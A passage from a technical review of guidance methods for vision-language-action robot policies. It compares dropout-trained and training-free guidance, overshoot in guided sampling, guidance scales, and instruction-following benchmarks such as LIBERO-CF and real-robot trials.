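| Ordinary π0.5 and a fully fine-tuned vision-only policy | 50.7 / 45.2 | 31.6 / 36.0 | 64.2 / 61.1 | 26.7 / 41.8 |

The dropout-trained network did far worse than π0.5 without any guidance. It could still control the robot, but in 86.5% of CF-Spatial trials it completed the scene's usual task instead of the one in the instruction, compared with 56.9% for ordinary π0.5. Fang and colleagues conclude that dropout weakened the network's language conditioning and made vision dominate its behavior.

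The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate dropout. Fang and colleagues give no dropout rate for this network and no result for it without guidance. They took ordinary π0.5 from an official release, but the dropout-trained network needed its own fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include a network fine-tuned in the same way without dropout. The fall from 39.3% to 9.5% therefore combines the effects of dropout, guidance and any other differences in fine-tuning.

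Guidance is the least likely cause because it improved grounding in the other three set-ups. If dropout had nearly eliminated the language gap, guidance would have had little effect in either direction, and the unguided network would also have scored close to 9.5%. Dropout on LIBERO's scenes, most of which have only one task, is a more likely cause, although an unusually high dropout rate or a poor fine-tuning run could have contributed.

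The other three guided set-ups differ little. Their grounding rates on CF-Spatial are indistinguishable, since the standard error of a difference is about two to three points with this many trials. The fully fine-tuned vision-only policy leads the training-free method in success by 4.3 points on CF-Spatial and 5.8 on CF-Long, about two standard errors in each case. Low-rank fine-tuning gives almost the same result on CF-Long but not on CF-Spatial. Across all of LIBERO-CF, a separate policy gave higher average grounding than the training-free method for each of the four VLAs tested.

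The success rates also limit how much can be claimed for any of these methods. On CF-Spatial, the training-free method cut completions of the wrong task by 23.6 points but raised completions of the right one by only 2.9. The robot completed neither task in many of the trials where guidance steered it away from its usual one.

### Guidance in a dropout-trained model

CogACT2 is a 2.4-billion-parameter VLA from Microsoft Research Asia and its academic partners. Liang and colleagues trained it with language and vision dropout, then ran it without guidance and with two kinds of guidance at w = 1.5. The reference prediction removes only the instruction in the first kind, as elsewhere in this report, and both the instruction and the images in the second. The table gives success rates in percent.

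| Test | No guidance | Instruction removed | Instruction and images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, clean scenes | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| RoboTwin, clean-to-random | 70.7 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| RoboTwin-Instr | 60.2 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 93.8 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| LIBERO-Pro | 61.8 | 63.2 | 62.1 |

RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. In its clean-to-random test, the policy learns from demonstrations in tidy scenes and is then tested with random distractor objects, backgrounds, lighting, table heights and instruction wording. At 100 episodes per task, the standard error of the 3.3-point gain is about 0.9 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. The 1.4-point gain on LIBERO-Pro, which changes objects, positions, wording and tasks, also looks real, since five runs of the guided model had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. Guidance barely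 reduced performance in clean scenes.

RoboTwin-Instr is the most direct test of instruction following. Within each group of episodes, the robot starts from pixel-identical images and only the instruction differs, for example to press a stapler or to lift it. Guidance added one percentage point, or roughly five of the 460 episodes, which is too little to establish an effect. The clearest gain came from a test that mostly changes the scene's appearance. Clutter may distort the image-only prediction, and guidance then moves the action away from that prediction. This is useful, but it differs from making a policy follow an instruction that conflicts with its usual behavior.

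### Why the images should stay

The difference between the full prediction and one without images or instruction has two parts:

v(o, ℓ) − v(∅, ∅) = [v(o, ℓ) − v(o, ∅)] + [v(o, ∅) − v(∅, ∅)]

The first bracket is the language gap, and the second is the effect of the scene alone, including any vision shortcut. If the unconditional prediction omits both the scene and the instruction, guidance multiplies both brackets by the same w, so it strengthens any vision shortcut along with the effect of the instruction.

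In the two-cup example, where −1 is the left cup and +1 the right, the policy's expected action at pure noise was −0.8 without the instruction and −0.4 with "pick up the right cup". Suppose the average over all scenes is 0. Removing only the instruction at w = 1.5 gives −0.8 + 1.5 · 0.4 = −0.2, which is closer to the right cup than −0.4 is. Removing both the scene and the instruction gives 1.5 · (−0.4) = −0.6, which is closer to the left cup. Liang and colleagues did not find such a reversal, only gains of 0 to 0.4 points, perhaps because the scene and the instruction usually agree in their tests.

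Removing all conditioning from the reference prediction, rather than only the instruction, saves computation. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, the null condition is a fixed set of learned tokens, so the large backbone that encodes the observation runs once and only the smaller action network runs again. If the reference prediction keeps the images, the backbone has to encode them again with the null instruction, because a VLA processes text and images together. Lu and colleagues avoid this choice by using separate scales for the two guidance terms, 1.5 for the image and 2 for the instruction, but they apply them to predicted images, not actions.

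### Why the two results can both be right

Separating the effect of dropout from that of guidance takes four runs: a network trained with dropout and one trained without it, each tested with and without guidance. Fang and colleagues report all but the unguided run with dropout. Liang and colleagues report only the two runs with dropout. Their comparison shows that guidance helps a model trained with dropout, but not how dropout itself affected the model. The published numbers would be the same if dropout had lowered clean-to-random success from 76% to 70.7% and guidance had then recovered 3.3 points.

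CogACT2's training data also differ. Its pretraining covers about 2.5 million robot episodes and includes data from ImageAct, a method that turns still images into robot motions with matching instructions. One image can yield many motions, such as approaching a mug from the left or from the right, so the instruction determines which motion is correct. When the instruction is removed from such an example, the network learns an average over several motions instead of learning to predict one motion from the image alone. ImageAct supplied about 16% of the pretraining samples. In a smaller ablation, adding its motion targets raised the RoboTwin-Instr score from 51.7% to 55.2%, a larger gain than guidance achieved on that test. Pretraining as a whole added 19.1 points on RoboTwin-Instr and 35.0 on clean-to-random.

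Broad pretraining alone can't be the explanation, because π0.5 had it too. The outcome may depend on whether training includes the null instruction only during narrow fine-tuning, as in the experiment on π0.5, or also during varied pretraining. Liang and colleagues mention using dropout in training but don't say at which stage.

CogACT2's LIBERO-Pro results are evidence against a general rule that dropout ruins language following. One part of that benchmark changes the target object or goal. After fine-tuning on LIBERO demonstrations, guided CogACT2 succeeded in 33.5% of these trials, against 25.3% for π0.5. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to dropout, but a network that had stopped using its instruction would probably not have outperformed π0.5.

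### Choosing a method

The choice of whether to use dropout depends first on how many tasks the fine-tuning data contain per scene. If the same starting image leads to several tasks, as in the can demonstrations of Sun and colleagues, dropout is a reasonable choice and avoids the extra memory a second model would take. If most scenes have one task, the evidence from π0.5 is a strong reason to leave the conditional policy unchanged and get the unconditional prediction elsewhere.

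For a policy that is already trained, the training-free method is the natural one to try first because it can be used immediately. Running the policy with an empty instruction indicates whether the method is likely to work. If the policy does the scene's usual task, its output is a fair approximation of a vision-only policy's. If it stalls or moves erratically, training a separate policy is worth the few hours it takes, provided the robot's computer has room for it.

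Developers who choose dropout should also fine-tune a second network the same way but without dropout, and compare the two at w = 1 on counterfactual instructions. They can't detect the damage from scores on the usual tasks, since the dropout-trained π0.5 was better than the original at doing what each scene suggested. If the dropout-trained network does worse in the comparison, guidance has to make up that loss before it improves on the policy trained without dropout.

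## Applying guidance while actions are generated

Once a policy can predict velocities with and without its instruction, guidance changes only the sampling loop. The developer has to choose the guidance scale w and the steps at which to apply it, and a poor choice can make the robot's hand move past the object it should pick up.

### The guided loop

Before the loop starts, the vision-language model processes the images twice, once with the instruction and once with the null instruction. Both sets of features stay the same for the whole call. The sampler then takes these steps:

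1. Draw random noise x once and set τ = 1.
2. Put two copies of x in one batch, pair each with one set of features, and run the action network to get v_cond and v_uncond.
3. Compute v_guided = v_uncond + w · (v_cond − v_uncond).
4. Replace x by x − v_guided/N and lower τ by 1/N.
5. Return to step 2 until τ reaches 0. What remains in x is the action chunk.

There is only one noisy action at any time, and both predictions start from it. If they started from different noisy actions x₁ and x₂, the gap between them would be

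v_cond − v_uncond = (x₁ − x₂)/τ − (Â_cond − Â_uncond)/τ

where Â is the clean action that the network expects. The first term has nothing to do with the instruction, and guidance would multiply it by w all the same. At τ = 1 it is the difference between two noise draws, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 for each number in the chunk. In the earlier two-cup example, the instruction changed the expected action by only 0.4, so the noise would have swamped it.

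### Combining finished chunks

Fang and colleagues apply guidance once, after generation. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), runs the policy to the end with the instruction and to the end without it, then computes

A_CAG = A_uncond + w · (A_cond − A_uncond)

CAG needs only two finished action chunks, so it also works for regression policies such as OpenVLA-OFT, which have no intermediate steps to guide. With a single sampling step (N = 1), CAG and the guided loop would give the same result.

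The starting noise also affects CAG's output. Suppose a flow-matching policy ignores its instruction and picks the right-hand one of two cups 10% of the time. If the two runs start from independent noise, they end at different cups in 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 18% of calls. In those calls, CAG would amplify a difference that language did not cause and send the hand past one of the cups. With the same starting noise, the two action chunks would be identical.

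Overshoot can happen even when the gap comes entirely from the instruction. Suppose one cup stands 10 cm to the left of the hand and another 10 cm to the right, and the instruction asks for the right-hand cup. Suppose also that a regression policy averages over the two cups, giving the right-hand one a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. The policy then moves the hand to −8 cm without the instruction and to +4 cm with it. The gap is 12 cm, so CAG sends the hand to −8 + 12w. At w = 1.5 the hand reaches the cup at +10 cm, but at w = 3 it goes to +28 cm, which is 18 cm too far. If the gripper tolerates an error of 1 cm, w must be between about 1.42 and 1.58.

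A scale that suits one prediction can overshoot on another. If the policy had already followed the instruction and moved to +10 cm, w = 1.5 would take the hand to +19 cm. Instructions for a scene's usual task are safer because the predictions with and without the instruction head for the same object, leaving little difference to amplify. That fits the real-robot tests of Fang and colleagues, in which CAG preserved performance on the usual tasks. Their robot also received new images after each chunk of 15 actions, so it had a chance to recover from an overshoot.

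### What the intermediate steps can correct

A flow-matching policy guided at every step can avoid the overshoot at w = 3. The table shows its positions in centimeters over ten steps, assuming exact predictions, noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a starting noise sample of 0.

| τ | Expected without instruction | Expected with instruction | Guided expectation | Noisy action after the step |
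|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −8.0 | +4.0 | +28.0 | +2.8 |
| 0.8 | −7.3 | +5.4 | +30.7 | +8.8 |
| 0.6 | +2.5 | +9.4 | +23.3 | +14.0 |
| 0.5 | +9.4 | +10.0 | +11.2 | +13.5 |
| 0.4 | +10.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 | +12.6 |
| 0.1 | +10.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |

The first step aims at +28 cm, as CAG does, but covers only a tenth of the distance. As the noisy action moves to the right, it becomes evidence for the right cup, and both predictions shift toward +10 cm. By τ = 0.4 the two predictions no longer differ, so the remaining steps are effectively unguided and bring the noisy action back to the cup.

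This correction depends on how well the network's unconditional prediction reflects where the noisy action is heading. If that prediction is too coarse, it still differs from the conditional one at the last step, τ = 1/N. The loop always returns the guided expectation from that step, so the difference enters the action multiplied by w and the hand overshoots. A policy with very few steps also has fewer opportunities for correction. *Habilis-β*, for example, distills its sampler from ten or more steps to two.

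In this idealized case, CAG would not help a flow-matching policy choose the right cup. With shared noise, the finished conditional and unconditional chunks both go to the right cup in 10% of calls and both go to the left cup in 30%, and CAG changes neither outcome. In the other 60%, the conditional chunk already goes to the right cup and the unconditional chunk goes to the left, so CAG at w = 1.5 sends the hand to +20 cm.

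CAG nevertheless made π0 and π0.5 touch the named object more often, so real policies must behave differently. Their chunks may blend several options instead of following one. A chunk also covers only part of a reach, and after an exaggerated first movement toward the named cup, the next images may make the policy more likely to continue toward it. The ablations by Fang and colleagues vary the source of the two predictions but not when the sampler combines them, so they don't show whether π0.5 would do better with guidance at every step.

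### Choosing the scale

Fang and colleagues tried a range of scales on π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. Larger scales made the policies fall back on the scene's usual task less often, but very large ones made their movements less accurate. They chose one value per policy: 1.5 for π0, π0.5 and a smaller VLA called X-VLA, and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT. They attribute the higher value to OpenVLA-OFT's greater reliance on visual input. This is consistent with the cup example. If the instruction moved the hand only from −8 to −2 cm, the gap would be 6 cm and CAG would need w = 3 to reach the cup.

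The type of error helps in choosing the guidance scale. In *VQActFlow*, a policy guided too weakly made smooth, competent movements on the wrong object, while one guided too strongly reached the right object but missed the grasp. The first error calls for a larger scale and the second for a smaller one, but a developer who records only success can't tell them apart.

### Limiting the guided velocity

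With w far above 1, the developers of *Habilis-β* saw overly aggressive motion. They therefore rescale the guided velocity to the length of the conditional one:

v_rescaled = v_guided · ‖v_cond‖ / (‖v_guided‖ + 10⁻⁶)

The small constant prevents division by zero. Rescaling keeps the direction of the guided velocity over the whole chunk and discards its extra length.

Rescaling can also shrink parts of the movement that the instruction does not affect. Suppose the cups are 20 cm in front of the hand and 10 cm to either side. Starting from zero noise, the conditional prediction is 4 cm right and 20 cm forward. Guidance at w = 3 changes this to 28 cm right and 20 cm forward, and rescaling then gives 16.6 cm right and 11.9 cm forward. This reduces the sideways overshoot but makes the forward reach too short, so later steps have to correct it. If the movement were only sideways, rescaling would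 return it to 4 cm and undo the guidance. The main experiments in *Habilis-β* don't compare runs with and without rescaling, so they don't show whether it helps.

### Guiding only some of the steps

Another way to limit the damage is to stop guidance before denoising ends. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, do this with a policy that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The guidance condition is a label for clockwise movement around the block rather than a language instruction. They compute the conditional and unconditional scores directly from stored demonstrations and add the difference to a trained diffusion policy's score only while the noise level is above a threshold.

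Mishra and Manchester give two reasons for the threshold. First, guidance only has to bring the noisy action into the desired behavior's basin of attraction, the region from which ordinary denoising leads to that behavior. Second, if the trained policy cannot produce the behavior, the gap does not close and the guidance term can become very large near the end. The guided policy matched the condition and scored 0.88 on the task. The unguided policy scored 0.90 but did not match the condition, and a policy built only from demonstrations that matched it scored 0.79. Mishra and Manchester don't report a run with guidance at every step, so these results support the whole procedure rather than the threshold alone.

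The two-cup example illustrates the first reason. From a starting noise of −7 cm, the ordinary policy ends at the left cup even with the instruction. Applying guidance at w = 3 during only the first three of ten steps brings it to the right cup, but applying it during only the last three does not. By then, both predictions point to the left cup, so there is almost no difference between them for guidance to amplify.

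*RoboPrompt* (2026) steers trained robot policies with occasional human input. It starts from a draft action and lets the policy refine it over a chosen number of denoising steps. For both flow-matching and diffusion policies, a few steps moved the action a long way, while the final steps changed it little. This is some evidence that the policy chooses its target early, because a late change of target would require a large movement, but the experiment measured only how far the action moved. The theory of Jin and colleagues also places the competition between alternatives early in generation.

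Guidance early in generation suits the choice of target, but other kinds of guidance may work better later. *VQActFlow* uses a critic, a second network that scores whether actions are feasible in the scene. The critic's influence grows as the policy's prediction becomes more definite, because early predictions mostly reflect noise.

### Early warnings from sequential control

The first results with classifier-free guidance on robot-like tasks were discouraging. In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) found that guidance could favor less common actions and reduce performance. They removed the observation from the unconditional prediction, so guidance favored actions distinctive of the current image.

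They illustrate the effect with a simulated claw machine, in which an agent sees toys from above and picks a point to grab. Suppose one image contains toys X and Y, which players choose equally often, and an equally common image contains only X. Without seeing the image, a model assigns X a probability of 0.75 and Y a probability of 0.25. For the image with both toys, guidance at w = 2 gives X a weight of 0.5²/0.75 = 0.33 and Y a weight of 0.5²/0.25 = 1. The agent now picks Y three times out of four, although players showed no preference. Over a sequence of actions, favoring unusual choices can lead the agent into situations that the demonstrations barely cover.

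In *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that guidance carried over poorly to control when the reference prediction used no observation. It worked better when the reference prediction used a slightly older observation. Guidance then pushes the action away from what the policy would have done a moment ago, which helps the policy react to changes.

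Neither result applies directly to guidance on instructions, where both predictions use the images and guidance amplifies the difference the instruction makes. But the same mechanism can operate within a task. If people usually lift a mug by the handle, occasionally lift it by the rim, and always turn it by the handle, then a handle grasp is weak evidence of which instruction they heard. Guidance toward "lift the mug" would then favor the rarer rim grasp.

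### Text guidance as a baseline

Park and colleagues tested ordinary text guidance as a baseline for their own method, Action Coherence Guidance (ACG), which is meant to make movement smoother. ACG gets its reference prediction by disabling attention between the actions of a chunk in some layers of the network. This produces a jerky chunk, and guidance pushes the policy away from it. Both predictions are conditioned on the instruction.

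The text baseline is Nvidia's GR00T-N1, fine-tuned with language dropout at a rate of 0.1. It was tested on two simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa and DexMimicGen (two-handed manipulation), and on two tasks with a real robot arm. The table gives average success or task scores in percent.

| Benchmark | No guidance | Text guidance | ACG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 32.6 | 35.0 | 39.3 |
| DexMimicGen | 40.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
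| Three Strawberries (real) | 43.6 | 50.0 | 74.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe (real) | 38.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Average | 38.8 | 42.5 | 53.6 |

Text guidance raised every score, but by less than some methods that don't use language. One of these, smoothing the network's internal features, reached an average of 44.9%. Text guidance did not make the movements smoother. The average change between successive actions went from 1.314 to 1.332 radians per second, which is within the variation between runs.

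Park and colleagues conclude that coherent movement matters more for manipulation than stronger conditioning. This holds for the tasks they tested, but those tasks leave little for guidance to improve. The real-robot policies each learned a single task, so choosing among tasks can't have been the main difficulty. Language also made little difference to average success in the RoboCasa pilot by Lian and colleagues. The real-robot gains from text guidance may have another cause, since the baseline received additional fine-tuning and each score comes from three runs of ten trials.

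### Guidance on discrete action codes

Text guidance had a much larger effect in *VQActFlow*, whose tasks often differ only in the instruction. This policy represents an action chunk as a short sequence of codes from a learned vocabulary of 512, each standing for a pattern of movement. Generation still starts from noise and proceeds in small steps. At each step, the network outputs a logit for every code at every position in the sequence, and guidance combines these logits instead of velocities:

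h_guided = h_uncond + w · (h_cond − h_uncond)

A softmax turns the guided logits into probabilities, the sampler uses them to compute a weighted average of the codes' vectors, and the velocity points toward that average. The average can't leave the range of the codes, however large w is. If one code stood for the left cup and another for the right, with the probabilities from the overshoot example, w = 3 would raise the probability of the right cup to 0.999. The expected position would be +9.98 cm, compared with +28 cm when guidance extrapolates positions directly. This may be why *VQActFlow* tolerates scales of 4 to 6, though such scales can still distort a movement by selecting a poor combination of codes.

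On LIBERO-Goal, success rose from 73.0% without guidance to 81.0% at a guidance scale of w = 4, then fell to 63.0% at w = 8. With 200 trials per scale, the gain at w = 4 is about two standard errors. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because w = 4 was the best of eight scales. The effect also varied by task, with success rising from 40% to 65% at opening the top drawer and putting the bowl inside, but falling from 90% to 75% at opening the middle drawer.

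In the clearest result, a Unitree G1 humanoid was told which of four objects on a table to put in a bin. In 80 trials per setting, guidance at w = 6 raised success from 23.8% to 57.5%. The improvement came from better object choice. The robot went for the wrong object in 41.3% of trials without guidance and 2.5% with it, while missed grasps of the right object did not become rarer, at roughly 35% without guidance and 40% with it.

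Guidance can also improve a policy that doesn't use discrete codes. On LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 tasks, guidance at w = 2 raised a continuous flow-matching policy from 76.2% to 78.3% and VQActFlow from 71.8% to 76.6%. VQActFlow scored higher than the continuous policy only with the critic added, reaching 79.3%. All these policies were trained from scratch on multi-task data, so the results don't show how the same methods would affect a large pretrained VLA.

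### Steering away from an average instruction

In *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried a different reference with Fast-WAM, a flow-matching policy that learns to predict video as well as actions. The policy still succeeded in 25.1% of episodes on a randomized version of the RoboTwin benchmark when given an instruction from a different task, which suggests that it partly acts on the scene alone.

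One method compares the velocity predicted for the actual instruction, v_task, with the velocity predicted for an average of 8,192 training instructions, v_mean. Both predictions use the same images, robot state, noisy action and flow time. Averaging weakens the task information without using empty text, though the average may be just as unlike the inputs the network was trained on.

The two velocities pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.94 to 0.95. Most of what they share is the movement from noise to any plausible action, which the sampler needs for every task, so subtracting v_mean outright damages generation. The guidance formula preserves the shared part because its weights, w and 1 − w, add up to 1.

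Zhan and colleagues remove the shared part in two stages. They first subtract the velocity that would leave the robot where it is, v_noop, which isolates the movement that the average instruction produces:

b = v_mean − v_noop

They then keep only the component r of b that is perpendicular to v_task, and subtract a small multiple of it:

v_corrected = v_task − s · r

With a fixed correction of this kind, applied during sampling without extra training, the policy succeeded in 92.7% of 1,000 randomized trials, compared with 92.1% for the ordinary policy. Zhan and colleagues judge the difference to be within run-to-run variation, and larger corrections did not steadily improve the success rate.

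They also used the correction, with s = 0.05, in 5,000 steps of fine-tuning that gave more weight to examples on which the correction would change the velocity most. The resulting policy uses the ordinary sampler, so it adds no computation at run time. The two best versions averaged 92.57% over clean and randomized scenes, compared with 91.93% after ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps. That gain of 0.64 points is less than two standard errors over 10,000 episodes per model and comes from one training seed. On reworded LIBERO instructions, one version gained 2.9 points on the hardest group and lost 3.1 on the easiest. RoboTwin leaves little room for improvement because ordinary success is already above 90%, and conflicting instructions would be a better test of whether the correction makes the policy follow language.

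### Time and memory

Guidance doubles the number of predictions but does not necessarily double the waiting time. When Fang and colleagues ran the two predictions of π0.5 in parallel, each chunk took about 50 milliseconds longer, an increase of roughly 60%. A robot that executes 20 actions per second completes about one action in that extra time.

Guidance in *VQActFlow* nearly doubles the time to compute each chunk, from 155 to 289 milliseconds. Each chunk contains 1.28 seconds of motion, and the robot can compute the next chunk while it carries out the current one, so it doesn't need to pause. Park and colleagues cut the overhead of ACG to about half of an ordinary prediction by reusing the outputs of the action network's early layers, which are identical in both of its predictions. Text guidance can't reuse these outputs, because the instruction affects the features that enter the action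 network. It can reuse the output of the image encoder, provided the encoder processes the images before they are combined with the text.

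## Testing whether guided policies follow instructions

Guidance is worth its extra computation only if it makes the robot follow instructions more often. A sound test keeps the scene fixed, changes the instruction to another feasible task, and separately measures how often the robot does the named task and how often it does the habitual task it learned in that scene.

### What to change and what to count

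A success rate counts taking the wrong cup and knocking over the right one equally as failures, so Fang and colleagues record contact as well as completion, for both the task named in the instruction and the robot's habitual task. The grounding rate measures how often the robot touches the named object, which can overstate how well it follows instructions when two tasks share an object. A robot told to put a cup in a basket gets credit for touching the cup even if it then stacks it on another cup, as it usually does.

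The new task must be feasible, since a robot that can't lift a heavy pan will fail whether or not the policy used the instruction. The layout must also be familiar from training, or unfamiliar images could explain a failure. It helps to start the guided and unguided policies from the same object positions, and to include the instruction for the task the policy usually performs as a control, to check whether guidance damages tasks that worked before.

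Rewording the instruction is a weaker test. *CounterAlign* (2026), a method that rewards a policy for matching its actions to the instruction, did no better than plain imitation when LIBERO-Pro reworded instructions or changed objects. *CounterAlign* suggests that these settings may make plain imitation look better than it is, because a policy can pass them by repeating the actions it learned for similar images. The method gained most where object positions or the task changed. Rewording is more informative in LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needs the instruction to choose its task.

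In *CofactVLA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that CAG, the guidance method of Fang and colleagues, can inflate noise and lead to unsafe movements because it subtracts the unconditional prediction from the conditional one. They instead amplify only the part of the conditional velocity that is perpendicular to the unconditional velocity. Their policy, built on π0.5, averages 98.5% on LIBERO, against 96.9% for π0.5, and 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus, which varies cameras, lighting, layouts and wording. Neither benchmark tests new tasks in familiar scenes, so neither score shows whether the policy follows instructions better than one with CAG. The LIBERO-Plus score may not be an improvement over ordinary π0.5, which *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* lists at 81.4% there.

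When a scene offers two equally feasible tasks, an experimenter can give opposing instructions and measure how much the robot's choices change. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) does this for a policy that generates a plan before acting. Among trials in which the robot grasped a bowl, it chose the requested one 97.4% of the time under one command and 67.2% under the other. Its rate of choosing the first bowl therefore fell from 97.4% to 32.8% when the command named the second, a shift of 64.6 percentage points. A policy that always took the same bowl would score 100% under one command but show no shift.

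Leaving out trials without a grasp can make a policy that often fails to grasp anything look good. Over all trials, the shift was only 42.5 points. The 95% interval for the larger shift, measured only in trials with a grasp, is 58.4 to 70.8 points and comes from resampling whole scenes instead of single trials. Resampling scenes is safer because trials in the same scene tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated trials.

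### LIBERO-CF and the effect of guidance

LIBERO-CF has four suites. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks with objects that were formerly in the background, CF-Object has 10 tasks that name a different object from the habitual one, CF-Long has 10 multi-step tasks, and CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that were absent from fine-tuning.

Fang and colleagues ran each policy 50 times per task, which should give 2,500 trials. The CF-Long percentages fit 450 trials rather than 500, so they probably cover nine tasks. The table gives average percentages over the four suites for training-free guidance and for guidance with a separate vision-only policy.

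| Policy | Guidance | Contact, named | Contact, habitual | Completion, named | Completion, habitual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | training-free | 5.8 | 81.9 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | vision-only | 11.3 | 65.4 | 2.1 | 41.0 |
| π0 | none | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0 | training-free | 31.9 | 59.3 | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| π0 | vision-only | 37.3 | 52.0 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
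| π0.5 | none | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5 | training-free | 40.5 | 59.8 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5 | vision-only | 46.3 | 52.2 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| X-VLA | none | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |
| X-VLA | training-free | 39.7 | 55.6 | 19.5 | 42.6 |
| X-VLA | vision-only | 41.0 | 51.6 | 17.1 | 31.1 |

π0.5 benefits most. With a vision-only policy, it touches the named object in 46.3% of trials instead of 30.8%, and completes the named task in 21.7% instead of 13.2%. The standard error of such a difference is about one point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But completions of the habitual task fall by 24.7 points while correct completions rise by only 8.5. The other 16 points or so are trials in which the robot now completes neither task, and their share grows from about 26% to 42%.

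In the other policies, guidance reduces habitual behavior with even less improvement in correct behavior. OpenVLA-OFT has the largest fall in habitual completions, from 78.6% to 41.0%, yet it completes the named task in only 2.1% of trials. On CF-Object, vision-only guidance cuts its habitual completions from 97.6% to 57.0%, but it never completes the named task, with or without guidance. An evaluation that counted only habitual completions would therefore rank guidance as most successful on OpenVLA-OFT. For π0, training-free guidance lowers habitual completions by 17.4 points, while correct completions stay at 9.6%. Vision-only guidance raises π0's correct completions by 0.8 points, which is within sampling error.

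On X-VLA, by contrast, training-free guidance raises both correct completions, from 13.8% to 19.5%, and habitual completions, from 39.3% to 42.6%. Fang and colleagues say habitual completions fall, but that is true only of the vision-only version. X-VLA seems to have become better at completing tasks, whether or not they were the ones instructed. Much of the gain in correct completions comes from CF-Long, where success rose from 47.6% to 59.1%.

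The effect of guidance on a single policy also varies between suites. On CF-Object, vision-only guidance raises π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 18.0%. On CF-OOD, it raises the contact rate from 20.7% to 36.4% but the success rate only from 6.9% to 10.3%, so the robot often reaches for the unfamiliar object and then fails to handle it.

To estimate how much room there was to improve, Fang and colleagues also removed the habitual object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. The results show roughly what each policy can do when nothing familiar competes with the named target, although less clutter may also make the task easier. The table compares these results with those from vision-only guidance in the original scenes.

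| Policy | Measure | No guidance | Guidance | Habitual object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | contact | 6.8 | 26.5 | 31.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | completion | 1.1 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| π0 | contact | 70.9 | 85.2 | 92.7 |
| π0 | completion | 34.4 | 36.7 | 51.1 |
| π0.5 | contact | 39.3 | 50.7 | 68.5 |
| π0.5 | completion | 24.4 | 31.6 | 54.4 |

Removing the object adds 30 points to π0.5's completion rate, while guidance adds 7.2, about a quarter as much. For π0, guidance achieves two thirds of the possible gain in contact but only a seventh of the possible gain in completion. π0 can evidently do many of these tasks, and with guidance it usually reaches the right object, but something in the guided movement or the presence of the old target still interferes with the rest of the task. Overshoot would fit this pattern, though these results aren't enough to confirm it.

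### When the instruction changes halfway through a task

*DeRail* (2026), by another group, tested training-free CAG in a setting that Fang and colleagues had not designed it for. The robot starts one familiar LIBERO-Goal task and receives the instruction for another after 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps. At that point the gripper's position still favors the old task, because in the demonstrations a gripper close to a bowl nearly always went on to grasp it. The experimenters discarded the old chunk's unexecuted actions at the switch, so these could not cause a failure.

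There were 90 pairs of tasks at each switching time. Without guidance, π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of trials after a switch at step 10 but only 34.4% at step 25. CAG improved its results at all four times:

| Switch at step | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| 15 | 73.3 | 82.2 |
| 20 | 52.2 | 56.7 |
| 25 | 34.4 | 41.1 |

With CAG, π0.5 had 19 more successes in 360 trials, a difference of between one and two standard errors. π0 had two fewer, and OpenVLA-OFT had the same number as before because gains at some times were offset by losses at others. On LIBERO-CF, training-free guidance also raised correct completions for π0.5 but hardly raised them for the other two.

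*DeRail* also introduces a steering method that uses the instruction for a competing task in the reference prediction, instead of leaving the instruction out. It identifies competing tasks by comparing the gripper's position with the paths in the demonstrations. This method beat CAG for all three policies at all four times, and brought π0.5 to 44.4% at step 25. It probably works better because the prediction without an instruction blends everything the robot might do in the scene, while the competing instruction isolates the behavior to avoid. But the developer needs a list of candidate tasks and, for the full method, their demonstrations.

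The same work includes a test that any developer could copy. The researchers fine-tuned a policy to obey "remain still" and gave that instruction in the middle of a task. When the gripper was already near an object, the robot often grasped it anyway. Remaining still requires no manipulation skill, so poor grasping can't explain the failure.

### Trials on a real robot

Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on a Franka robot arm, using a separate vision-only policy for guidance. Each scene had one habitual task with 20 demonstrations and two other tasks with one demonstration each, except that the tasks involving the Rubik's Cube and the basketball had none. The robot attempted each instruction ten times, with varied object positions. The table shows how many times out of ten it moved toward the named target and how many times it completed the task, first without guidance and then with it.

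| Habitual task | New instruction | Went for named target | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke | Sprite | 10 → 10 | 6 → 8 |
| | Fanta | 9 → 10 | 6 → 7 |
| Pick up the tape | mustard | 6 → 10 | 3 → 6 |
| | Pringles | 8 → 10 | 2 → 4 |
| Pick up the middle cup | left cup | 2 → 3 | 1 → 3 |
| | right cup | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
| Pick up the corn can on the table | can on the plate | 8 → 7 | 6 → 7 |
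| | can in the bowl | 5 → 6 | 4 → 6 |
| Stack the cups | cup on the plate | 7 → 10 | 2 → 7 |
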